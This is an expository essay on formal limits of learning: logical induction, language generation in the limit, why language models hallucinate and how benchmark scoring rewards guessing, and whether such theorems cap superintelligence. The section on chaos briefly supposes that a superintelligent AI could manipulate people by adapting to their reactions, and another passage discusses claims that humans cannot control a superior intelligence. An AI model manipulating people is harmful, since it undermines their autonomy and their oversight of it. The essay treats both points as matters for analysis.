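Forecasts can also be about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The claim about the digit is either provable or refutable, so its probability must be 1 or 0 even before anyone has done the calculation.

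Probabilities are coherent if every theorem has probability 1, every refutable statement has probability 0, and the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true add up to the probability that one of them is true. No program can compute coherent probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. If one could, another program could go through the statements in order and adopt each statement or its negation, whichever was more probable together with everything already adopted.

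At least one of the two would always have a probability above zero, so the program would never adopt a contradiction. It would list a consistent and complete set of axioms for arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) avoids this impossibility by letting the probabilities change over time. Its algorithm computes new probabilities each day, and these become coherent only in the limit. The algorithm is meant to give sensible probabilities to statements before a slower process, which proves theorems one after another, reaches them.

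### The market criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents on every later day. A market that no permitted trader can exploit meets the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

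A trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two statements must be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a simpler market that pays only when someone proves a statement. An undecidable statement and its negation would both be worthless in that market, whereas a logical inductor's probabilities for the two add up to one in the limit.

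Self-reference could still let a trader profit at any price. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Like Kakade and Foster's blurred test, this rule removes the sharp change that the paradox depends on.

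The algorithm combines all the permitted traders into one, adding a new trader each day. It gives each trader a budget, and smaller stakes to those later in the list. On day n, it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be. The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below $1. If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader can.

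This resembles Solomonoff's mixture, but here a program can list all the members by attaching a time limit to every program and ignoring those that exceed it. The market may run longer than any trader's limit, so no trader can beat it just by calculating its prices in advance. Putnam's procedure could still construct a sequence that contradicts the market's prices, but only by using as much computation as the market.

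### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement converges and that the limiting prices are coherent. Prices can also become accurate long before any proof appears. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and the program takes longer and longer to run. The market eventually gives a high probability to "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" by day n, although checking that case might take a million times longer. It can learn the pattern from the cases already proved.

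If the digits of π at certain enormous positions look random to every permitted trader, the market eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7. It is also calibrated in a limited sense. Among the provable or refutable statements to which the market assigns a probability of about 80%, the share that are true converges to 80%, if it converges at all.

The share may never settle, though. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a distant digit of π determines whether the statements in each group are all true or all false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each statement, but after a billion true statements in a row, the market's record looks very poor.

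A logical inductor also has to give up a property that many people would want, which is that its probability for a general claim approaches 1 as it checks more and more cases and all of them turn out true. No computable method can have this property and also become coherent in the limit. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor for it comes to assign a high probability to the claim that no proof of n symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction. But its probability that no proof of any length does so does not approach 1, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

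### The cost in computation and time

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It finds prices by trying one set after another, and for each set it checks every combination of truth values for the statements the traders mention. With 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The algorithm also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a particular decision.

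The guarantees don't include a deadline. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem, a day after which the theorem's price would always be above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. To decide whether a statement was a theorem, the program could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that missed one of these deadlines. One of the searches would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof, and the price of any other statement settles below $1 and so misses some deadline. But no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can calculate such deadlines for every theorem, however the designers build the market.

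Designers can still choose how much computation the market uses. If they admit only traders that take at most about n² steps on day n, the market can run faster. But its guarantee then holds only against those traders, and it may miss patterns that take longer to find.

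## Saying only true things versus covering everything

A predictor must guess every bit, so an opponent who knows its method can always make the guess wrong. A generator can choose its output, so if it can't determine whether a string belongs to its target, it can output a safer one. Generators can therefore succeed at tasks where other learners fail, but a generator that outputs only safe strings may omit much of its target.

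### Learning a set from its members

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the problem as a game. The learner knows a list of candidate sets, each of them infinite. The list may also be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning that the sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An opponent secretly picks one set as the target and shows its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. After each example, the learner outputs a string that it hasn't been shown, and nobody tells it whether the output was right. The learner generates in the limit if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to the target.

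Suppose the target is either the set of all integers or one of the sets L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, where Lᵢ contains every integer from −i upward. L₃, for example, contains −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. A learner that outputs ever larger positive numbers is always right, because every possible target contains them, but it never produces a negative number. If the smallest number it has seen is −3, outputting −4 could be wrong, because the target may be L₃.

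In 1967 Mark Gold studied a harder version of this game, in which the learner must name the target. He proved that this is often impossible, even for the regular languages, which are the sets that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise. It is also impossible for the integer example. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses L₀, which it must eventually do because L₀ might be the target. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses L₁, then shows −2, and so on. Over the whole game the opponent shows every integer, so the target is "all integers", but the learner has named a wrong set infinitely many times.

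A learner that always names the smallest set that fits the examples will eventually be right about every Lᵢ but never about "all integers". A learner that always names "all integers" will be wrong about every Lᵢ. More computation doesn't help, because this argument applies to any rule for turning examples into guesses, whereas Putnam's diagonal argument applies only to computable predictors.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow identification. Each candidate needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its members that no strictly smaller candidate also contains. A program must also be able to list the tell-tales. The number −3 is a tell-tale for L₃. "All integers" has none, because any finite set of integers also fits inside some Lᵢ. Prior knowledge that the target has a smallest member would solve this problem, because the learner could cross "all integers" off the list. Naming the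 smallest set that fits would then always work in the end.

### Generating without knowing the target

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit, unlike identification, is possible for every countable list. The obvious method of generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. If "all integers" comes first, it always fits, so the learner might keep outputting numbers like −50 when the target is L₃.

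The method looks for candidates that are small and fit the examples. A candidate is critical if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the learner finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs its first member that the opponent hasn't shown.

This works because only finitely many candidates come before the target on the list. Each either contains the whole target or lacks some member of it, and those that lack a member drop out when the opponent shows it. Once all of those have dropped out, the target is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must be a subset of the target, so the output is valid even if the learner is using the wrong candidate.

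In the integer example, suppose the list runs "all integers", L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and the learner goes through the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2. The target is L₀, and the opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step 1 the learner considers only "all integers" and outputs −1, which is wrong. At step 2 it also considers L₀, which fits and is a subset of "all integers", so it outputs 2 and makes no more mistakes.

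If the target is "all integers" and the opponent reveals negative numbers slowly, the same learner never tries a negative number below the smallest it has seen from step 2 on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early mistakes to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods. They compare its later caution to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every valid generator must give up breadth.

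The guarantee also sets no limit on how long the learner will take. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, improved on this with a method that needs only a fixed number of different examples for each target, whatever order they come in. But their learner must be able to tell whether a group of candidates has infinitely many strings in common. They prove that checking individual strings against individual candidates isn't enough, even when there are only two candidates.

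### Validity against breadth

Charikar and Pabbaraju consider an opponent that stops showing examples at some point, after which the learner keeps generating forever. They ask whether the learner can then make only finitely many mistakes and still output every member of the target that it hasn't already seen or output. They prove that no learner can do this for the integer example.

The proof resembles Gold's. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner, if it saw no more examples, would output only finitely many numbers below 0. This has to happen because the target might be L₀. The opponent then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner would output only finitely many numbers below −1, and so on. The opponent eventually shows every integer, so the learner should eventually cover them all. But at the end of every stage it would still miss infinitely many negative numbers.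 The same argument rules out a randomized learner that succeeds with probability above one half at every late enough step.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) covers many more lists. It proves that if a list doesn't allow identification, no generator on it can have both validity and exact breadth. Exact breadth means that the strings the generator could output are exactly the members of the target it hasn't seen. The theorem requires that a program be able to decide whether the generator could ever output a given string. This is true of any generator that writes one piece of text at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each piece, which includes language models, even those that call other programs.

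Under this condition, a generator can be used to identify the target. After seeing n examples, one adds them to the set of the generator's possible outputs and names the first candidate on the list that agrees with this combined set on the first n strings of the language. Once the generator has exact breadth, this procedure must settle on the target, so no such generator can exist if the list doesn't allow identification. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the obstacle remains when the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent.

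In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), the same three researchers dropped the condition on the generator and found that exact breadth is possible if and only if the list meets Angluin's condition. They also studied approximate breadth, where the generator makes no errors but may miss finitely many members. This needs only a weaker form of Angluin's condition, in which a smaller candidate may contain the tell-tale if it lacks only finitely many members of the larger one. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found that their version of breadth is also possible exactly when this weaker condition holds.

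A second list, from Charikar and Pabbaraju, shows the difference. Its candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer, "all integers except that one".

| What the learner must eventually achieve | All integers, or all from −i upward | All integers, or all but one |
|---|---|---|
| Only valid outputs | Possible | Possible |
| Only valid outputs, missing finitely many members | Impossible | Possible |
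| Only valid outputs, missing no members | Impossible | Impossible |
| Only valid outputs, missing finitely many members, from a set that stops changing | Impossible | Impossible |

On the second list, a learner can achieve approximate breadth by limiting its possible outputs at step t to the integers more than t away from zero. This range eventually excludes the missing integer, if there is one, and at each step it excludes only finitely many others. But the range never stops changing. Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator stable if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, and they prove that a stable generator needs Angluin's full condition even for approximate breadth. On this list, a stable learner would have to settle on a set of nearly all the integers after seeing only finitely many, and any of the unseen ones might be the missing one.

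These theorems are about guarantees that hold for every target on the list. A learner that always generates from "all integers" produces only valid output and misses nothing if that is the target. Breadth is also a strict requirement, since a learner that misses infinitely many strings fails even if nobody would ever want those strings.

### Examples of what is not in the set

Kalavasis and colleagues also found that a learner can achieve both validity and exact breadth for every countable list if it sees strings outside the target, labelled as such, as well as strings inside it.

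In the integer example, the opponent now eventually shows every integer and labels each one "in" or "out". The learner uses the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. If the target is L₃, the label "out" on −4 rules out "all integers", and the label "in" on −3 rules out L₀, L₁ and L₂. The learner then uses L₃ and can output all of it. If the target is "all integers", no "out" label appears, and the learner stays with its first guess.

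The obvious method, which failed before, now works because a label can rule out a candidate that is too large. It works for any countable list, since each wrong candidate before the target differs from the target on some string, and the label on that string rules it out. This simple learner does something that no learner, however intelligent, can do from positive examples alone.

A learner can also get this information by asking questions. Charikar and Pabbaraju note that identification becomes possible for many lists if the learner can ask whether any string it chooses belongs to the target. In the integer example, the learner could ask about −1, −2, −3 and so on, and use "all integers" until it gets a "no".

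Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in later training, when people or programs mark some of a language model's answers as bad, could similarly reduce false statements without narrowing what the model says. But the theorem assumes that the labels are always correct and eventually cover every string. Human raters judge only a small sample of possible answers and sometimes make mistakes.

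### Buying coverage with rare errors

Without negative examples, a learner can still cover more if it is allowed to keep making mistakes. In the integer example, suppose it outputs non-negative numbers in order, except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it tries the next negative number it hasn't seen or tried. In a million steps it makes 1,000 such attempts, so at most 0.1% of its outputs are wrong, and this share keeps shrinking. If the target is "all integers", the learner will have seen or tried −1,000 by step one million, and it will reach every other negative number in time. If the target is L₃, the learner never stops making mistakes, but they become rarer.

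Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, prove that errors of this kind are sometimes necessary. They arrange all strings in a fixed order of preference and count a string as covered only if the learner outputs it by a deadline that depends on its place in the order. For some lists, whatever the deadlines, the opponent can push the coverage of a learner that eventually stops making mistakes as close to zero as it likes. The integer example is such a list if the non-negative numbers appear further and further apart among the negative ones in the order of preference.

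A learner whose error rate only has to shrink towards zero can cover half of the target on time. No learner can guarantee more than half, because the opponent can show the other half first. The deadlines must also grow more than proportionally with a string's place in the order. If they were proportional, the learner in the integer example would have to spend a fixed share of its steps on untested negative numbers, so its error rate wouldn't shrink to zero.

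This result depends on deadlines. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that without deadlines, a learner can cover half of any target on a countable list and make only finitely many mistakes. This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the learner keeps receiving examples. For instance, once the opponent shows −100, the learner can safely output −99.

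Panigrahi and colleagues then consider collections too large to list. For some of these, a learner can generate only if it may make infinitely many mistakes, though the mistakes can be so rare that their rate falls to zero. Other collections require a rate above zero. For any such rate, the researchers construct a collection that a learner can generate from at that rate but not at any lower one.

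For some collections, the learner cannot achieve any coverage, however many errors it is allowed. One example is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers. The opponent never shows any number the learner outputs, so the finished target contains none of them. Panigrahi and colleagues also describe a collection where valid generation is possible but coverage stays at zero, however many mistakes are allowed. There are only countably many programs, so any collection too large to list must contain sets that no program can describe. These results may therefore have little bearing on practical problems.

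### Learners that must always fit their data

Tolerating mistakes can also help a learner that has to identify its target. In the mid-1970s, Jānis Bārzdiņš, and also Lenore and Manuel Blum, found that programs that must always fit the data they have seen can learn fewer things than programs without that requirement.

Suppose a learner sees a sequence of whole numbers, one at a time. After each number it names a program, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on one that prints the whole sequence. Suppose also that each sequence has only finitely many entries above 1, and that the last of these is the code number of a program that prints the whole sequence. A learner succeeds on all such sequences if it always names the program whose code number is the latest entry above 1. But its early guesses may contradict the data, because earlier entries above 1 can be the code numbers of unrelated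 programs.

A learning program whose guesses must fit the data at every step can't learn all these sequences. Each guess is a program, and no program prints both 0 and 1 as the next entry, so at least one of those entries would make the learner change its guess. A programmer can write a program that first prints its own code number, then at each step works out which entry would make the learner change its guess and prints that entry. The resulting sequence is one of those described above, but the learner never settles on a guess.

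This cost affects only learners that are themselves programs. A learner without that limit could go through a list of all programs and name the first one that fits, and it would eventually be right. The halting problem prevents any program from doing this.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Actual language models have to answer after a finite amount of training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both main stages of training.

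In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. The result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even if every statement in the text is true, by comparing generation with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. The model can act as a judge by accepting any string to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. The test for this judge consists half of valid text and half of errors picked at random. Then

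error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often the model produces strings that it would accept and how often such strings occur in the training text.

The proof starts from the fact that twice the judge's error rate is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. The model outputs each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model outputs an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is, to within δ, the probability that the model outputs a string the judge would reject. Such a string is either an error or one of at most |V| valid strings, each with probability at most 1/|E|. Adding the bounds on the two shares gives the inequality.

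The gap δ is a mild measure of calibration, and training on logarithmic loss tends to make it small. The term |V|/|E| is also small for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. So if a model can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it will usually state wrong ones.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, Alan Turing's estimate implies that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear in it at all. A model that closely imitates the text will state birthdays for these people too, and it will have to guess them. The formal guarantee is slightly weaker. With δ at zero, the error rate is at least about 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for one million. *Calibrated Language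 Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that didn't allow for prompts or for the answer "I don't know".

A more capable model can avoid some other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The prompt contains all the information needed to count the letters, but no amount of reasoning can recover a birthday that follows no pattern and isn't in the data.

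### Abstention and scoring

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong, though it would cover very little. By their inequality, a model that makes no false statements must have a large δ, so it can't imitate its training text closely. Panigrahy and Sharan prove separately that a system that is accurate and trusted must decline some questions that people can answer.

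Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for the errors that remain after later training. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

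They propose that each question state a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The expected scores for a model that is 60% sure of its answer are as follows.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
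|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | Abstain |

If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single model will do best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best under all of them by adjusting its caution.

One objection is that the argument shows what the usual scoring rewards but not how many false statements it causes. Developers train models on much more than these tests, so changing the scoring might have only a modest effect. The remedy also requires a model to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities it gave closely matched its accuracy before the later stage of training but matched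 it less closely afterwards.

Others doubt that the tests have to change first. *I-CALM* (2026) proposes stating the rewards and penalties in the user's prompt, without changing the tests or the model. Plain instructions can also have a large effect, though with some loss of coverage. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 50 questions, some of which the models should have declined to answer. When instructed to abstain in such cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all of those questions, but also 10% of the questions they could have answered.

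## From formal limits to claims about superintelligence

A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Theorems about learners, formal systems and generators don't mention superintelligence, so anyone who argues from them that it would achieve little needs further premises. The general argument is:

1. A theorem limits every system in some class.
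2. Any AI, however capable, belongs to that class.
3. The limit affects tasks that matter.
4. On those tasks, people are already close to the limit.
5. A more intelligent system would therefore gain little over people.

Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion roughly fits this pattern, with a no-free-lunch theorem as the first premise.

### The four premises

The first premise is usually true, but some well-known "impossibility results" aren't theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy list 44 results in a table and mark 31 as proved, some of them only under strong assumptions. They mark eight as unproved in at least one version, including Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of success stops being a good one when people aim for it. They mark the other five as argued without full rigour, including the claim that people can't control a superior intelligence. They point out that the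 argument for this claim would apply equally to controlling another person, or even oneself, which suggests that its definition of control is too strict.

The second premise is true of theorems about all programs, because any AI that runs on a computer is a program. Other theorems have conditions that an AI may not meet. For example, a generator that also sees labelled examples of what lies outside its target can achieve both validity and full breadth. A theorem that covers every AI generally covers people too, although Lucas and Penrose denied this for Gödel's theorem. A limit that applies to both doesn't show how much better than people an AI could become.

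The third premise is harder to establish because most of these theorems rule out only perfection. No program solves the halting problem in every case, but one might still solve it for every program that anyone cares about. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also discuss a proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a superhuman AI will do. They ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough, a question that no theorem answers.

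Some limits do affect ordinary tasks, such as recalling people's birthdays, which language models sometimes get wrong. But that limit depends on a fact about birthdays that isn't part of any theorem.

The fourth premise needs a number for the limit and a measurement of current performance in the same units. Sorting is a rare case where both exist. A program that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time must distinguish between all possible orders of the list, and each comparison has only two outcomes, so sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million. No system, however intelligent, can reduce that maximum by more than about 2.4% unless it stops comparing pairs and, for example, sorts numbers by their digits.

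Nobody has a comparable number for scientific research, medicine or politics. The argument therefore depends on its third and fourth premises, and the theorems alone establish neither. Even if people were close to the limit on some task, the conclusion would apply only to how well they do it. A machine that diagnosed patients no better than the best doctor would still change medicine if each diagnosis took one second and cost a penny.

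### Whether brains are already near the limit

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued for something like the fourth premise without relying on a theorem. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website The Technium, argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly thinks every mind has a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He thinks a mind that did everything would do nothing as well as a specialist. He adds that everything physical is finite, so intelligence must be too, and asks what evidence there is that people aren't already at or near the maximum.

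The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this argument the same year in an essay now on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, engineering and thought. He doesn't rely on the no-free-lunch theorem itself because it covers all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. His analogy is a superorganism that withstands heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survives more than a tardigrade, reproduces faster than any bacterium and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Evolution has never produced such a creature, because an adaptation to one environment is usually a disadvantage in others. Hoel thinks a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason.

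The analogy suggests that no system will be the best at everything, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Hoel draws. A superintelligence would only have to be better than people, and it could be that even if a specialized system beat it in every field. It could also use those specialized systems, as people use calculators. In a later note, Hoel accepts that single AI systems now do well at many tasks and expects human-level general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

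A reader commenting below the essay answers Kelly's question about the maximum by comparing intelligence to speed. Nothing travels faster than light, but machines can still move much faster than people. A sprinter runs at about one thirty-millionth of the speed of light, so the existence of a limit doesn't suggest that people are near it.

The blogger Kaura replied to both writers in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura agrees that no mind can be the best at everything, but argues that the trade-offs in human brains come largely from biology:

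- Energy and heat: thinking takes a lot of energy for an animal, and a larger brain would also have to get rid of more heat.
- Skull size: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright.
- Cell size: smaller neurons could be packed more closely and communicate faster, but human neurons are already near the size at which they would start to fire at random.
- History: evolution can only modify what already exists, and it selected people for having children and getting on in groups, not for science.

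An AI has different constraints from a person. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a server with eight AI chips can draw around 10,000. An AI can also change its trade-offs from one task to the next by switching parts of itself on or off, which people can do only to a small extent.

Kaura also points out that mental abilities tend to go together in people, so someone with a good memory is more likely than average to reason well. If every brain were at the limit and memory could improve only if reasoning got worse, the correlation should be negative. This is good evidence that most people are below whatever limit applies to human brains. It is weaker evidence about how far a mind could surpass the most able people.

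Kaura accepts that AI systems will have necessary trade-offs too, but says we can't tell where they lie from what we know about brains. One commenter with a background in statistics asked about the limits on sorting and on what anyone can learn from a fixed amount of noisy data. Those limits don't depend on biology, so Kaura's reply doesn't remove them.

Kelly argues more convincingly that no intelligence could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because it would also need many experiments. This agrees with the lower bounds proved by Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber, which hold for every method given the same data. How much the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence depends on how much scientists have missed in the data they already have and how quickly the system could collect more.

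### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They say people can be close to the limit on a task for two reasons. The task may be so easy, like noughts and crosses, that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

Chaotic systems can produce tasks of the hard kind. In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. If an error doubles every τ days, starts at size d and makes the forecast useless at size D, then the forecast is useful for

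τ × log₂(D/d) days

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day and the forecast becomes useless once they are about 1,000 times their initial size. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only ten days, and instruments a million times more precise would add twenty. Heninger and Johnson report that actual forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Quantum mechanics also sets a minimum size for the initial error, so better instruments can't extend the forecast forever.

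This argument comes closest to supplying the fourth premise, because for a well-understood chaotic system one can estimate the limit and compare it with current forecasts. But it covers only some tasks, and Heninger and Johnson say there are undoubtedly many others where AI could far surpass people. Forecasters can often predict a chaotic system's averages, such as how much rain falls in a typical April, though in more complicated kinds of chaos the averages also change unpredictably.

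Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They have evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is an open question whether the whole brain does. Even if it does, manipulation may not need long-range prediction. When someone balances a broom upright on one hand, small errors also grow exponentially, but the person only has to watch the broom and keep correcting. A manipulator who can see how someone reacts may be able to adjust in the same way.

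They also argue that chaos could make it much harder to build an AI by copying a brain, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron might not behave like the real one. This problem doesn't affect today's language models, which aren't copies of brains.

### A proposed limit on certainty and scope

Some writers have recently proposed new trade-offs for all AI systems. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, defines a system's certainty C as 1 minus its probability of error on the input it handles worst. Its scope S is the Kolmogorov complexity of its set of possible inputs plus that of its set of possible outputs. The conjecture is that there is a constant k such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI satisfies

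C × S ≤ k

Any system with a scope greater than k would then make some mistakes, no matter how much training or engineering went into it.

Floridi says the conjecture is unproved and, if forced to choose, he would guess that it is a regularity observed in practice, not a theorem. He supports it with parallels to the no-free-lunch theorems, the halting problem, the larger samples that richer hypothesis classes need, and the fact that more expressive logical languages are usually harder to reason in. These results are well established, but none of them implies the inequality.

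As written, the inequality appears to be false. A footnote requires k to be less than 1. Floridi's example of a system with low scope is a calculator for single digits. It never makes mistakes, so C is 1. Describing its inputs and outputs takes at least a few bits, so C × S is more than 1. Floridi could exclude the calculator as insufficiently expressive, but he also uses Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as an example of high certainty. If Coq's scope were 1,000 bits, its certainty would have to be below 0.001, so it would get some input wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

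Choosing a larger k doesn't solve the problem. A directory of a million random ten-digit phone numbers has a complexity of more than ten million bits, but a program that looks up numbers in it can be right every time. A long enough directory would exceed any k. By contrast, the set of all possible texts, which a chatbot has to handle, has a very short description. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a poor guide to how much of the world a system can handle.

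The definition of certainty is also too coarse. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, C is 1 if it never makes mistakes and 0 if it gets even one input in a billion wrong.

Nobody can currently prove that a system for open-ended tasks will never make a mistake. Floridi advises combining a small component that engineers have verified with a larger one that they can't. For example, a car might have a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets camera images. This advice is sensible whether or not the conjecture is true.

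### A trilemma for questions with no single answer

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, considers questions whose premises allow more than one answer. One example is which of two students should get a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. A rule based on merit favours A and a rule based on need favours B, but the question doesn't specify which rule to use.

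Venugopal conjectures that a language model's answer to such a question can't always be strongly correct, unbiased and decisive at once. An answer is strongly correct if it follows from the premises, unbiased if it doesn't favour one option without support from the premises, and decisive if it picks an option.

Although Venugopal calls this a conjecture, it follows from the definitions. The premises imply neither A nor B, so neither answer is strongly correct, and choosing either one without a rule counts as biased. A decisive answer therefore fails both of the other tests. This means a model can either be decisive or have the other two properties, whereas the word "trilemma" might suggest that it could have any two of the three.

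The name refers to the CAP theorem about databases that keep copies of their data on several computers. When the connection between the computers fails, the database must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in 2002. The comparison with language models is only an analogy, so the theorem doesn't support the claim about them.

More intelligence wouldn't help a model deduce a rule that the premises don't contain. The model could look up the scholarship's published rules or ask the user what the scholarship is for, but either would add new premises. It could also reply "A if you care most about merit, B if you care most about need", which is often the most useful answer. A committee of people couldn't deduce the rule either, so the trilemma doesn't show how far an AI could surpass them.

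### Limits that more computation can't remove

The opposite mistake is to assume that enough intelligence can overcome any limit. A real system has to work from limited data, which may not contain the answer. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence to which nothing would be uncertain, but he assumed that it already knew every force in nature and the position of every object.

Suppose the price of a house is the value of its land plus the value of its building, and the records show only the total. In one town, each plot is worth £100,000 and each building £200,000. In another, each plot and each building is worth £150,000. The totals scatter around £300,000 in exactly the same way in both towns, so any method for estimating land values from the totals gives the same average answer in both. Since the true land values are £50,000 apart, that average must be wrong by at least £25,000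 in at least one of the towns.

This proof holds however much computing power the method has and however many sales it learns from. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this kind of problem indistinguishability, and say that "no amount of data" can solve it if different causes produce the same data. A different kind of data can solve it, and here the sale of a few empty plots would be enough.

A similar result applies to preferences. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. An observer can't work out from behaviour alone what people want and how well they pursue it, even by favouring simple explanations. An AI that tried to learn human values from behaviour would therefore need further assumptions, however intelligent it was.

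Cryptographers deliberately use indistinguishability. With a one-time pad, the sender encrypts a message using a random key that is as long as the message and never used again. The same six intercepted letters spell ATTACK under one key and DEFEND under another, and all keys are equally likely. No computer can recover the message from those letters alone. A very capable spy might steal the key or persuade the sender to reveal it, but would then succeed by getting more information rather than by calculating better.

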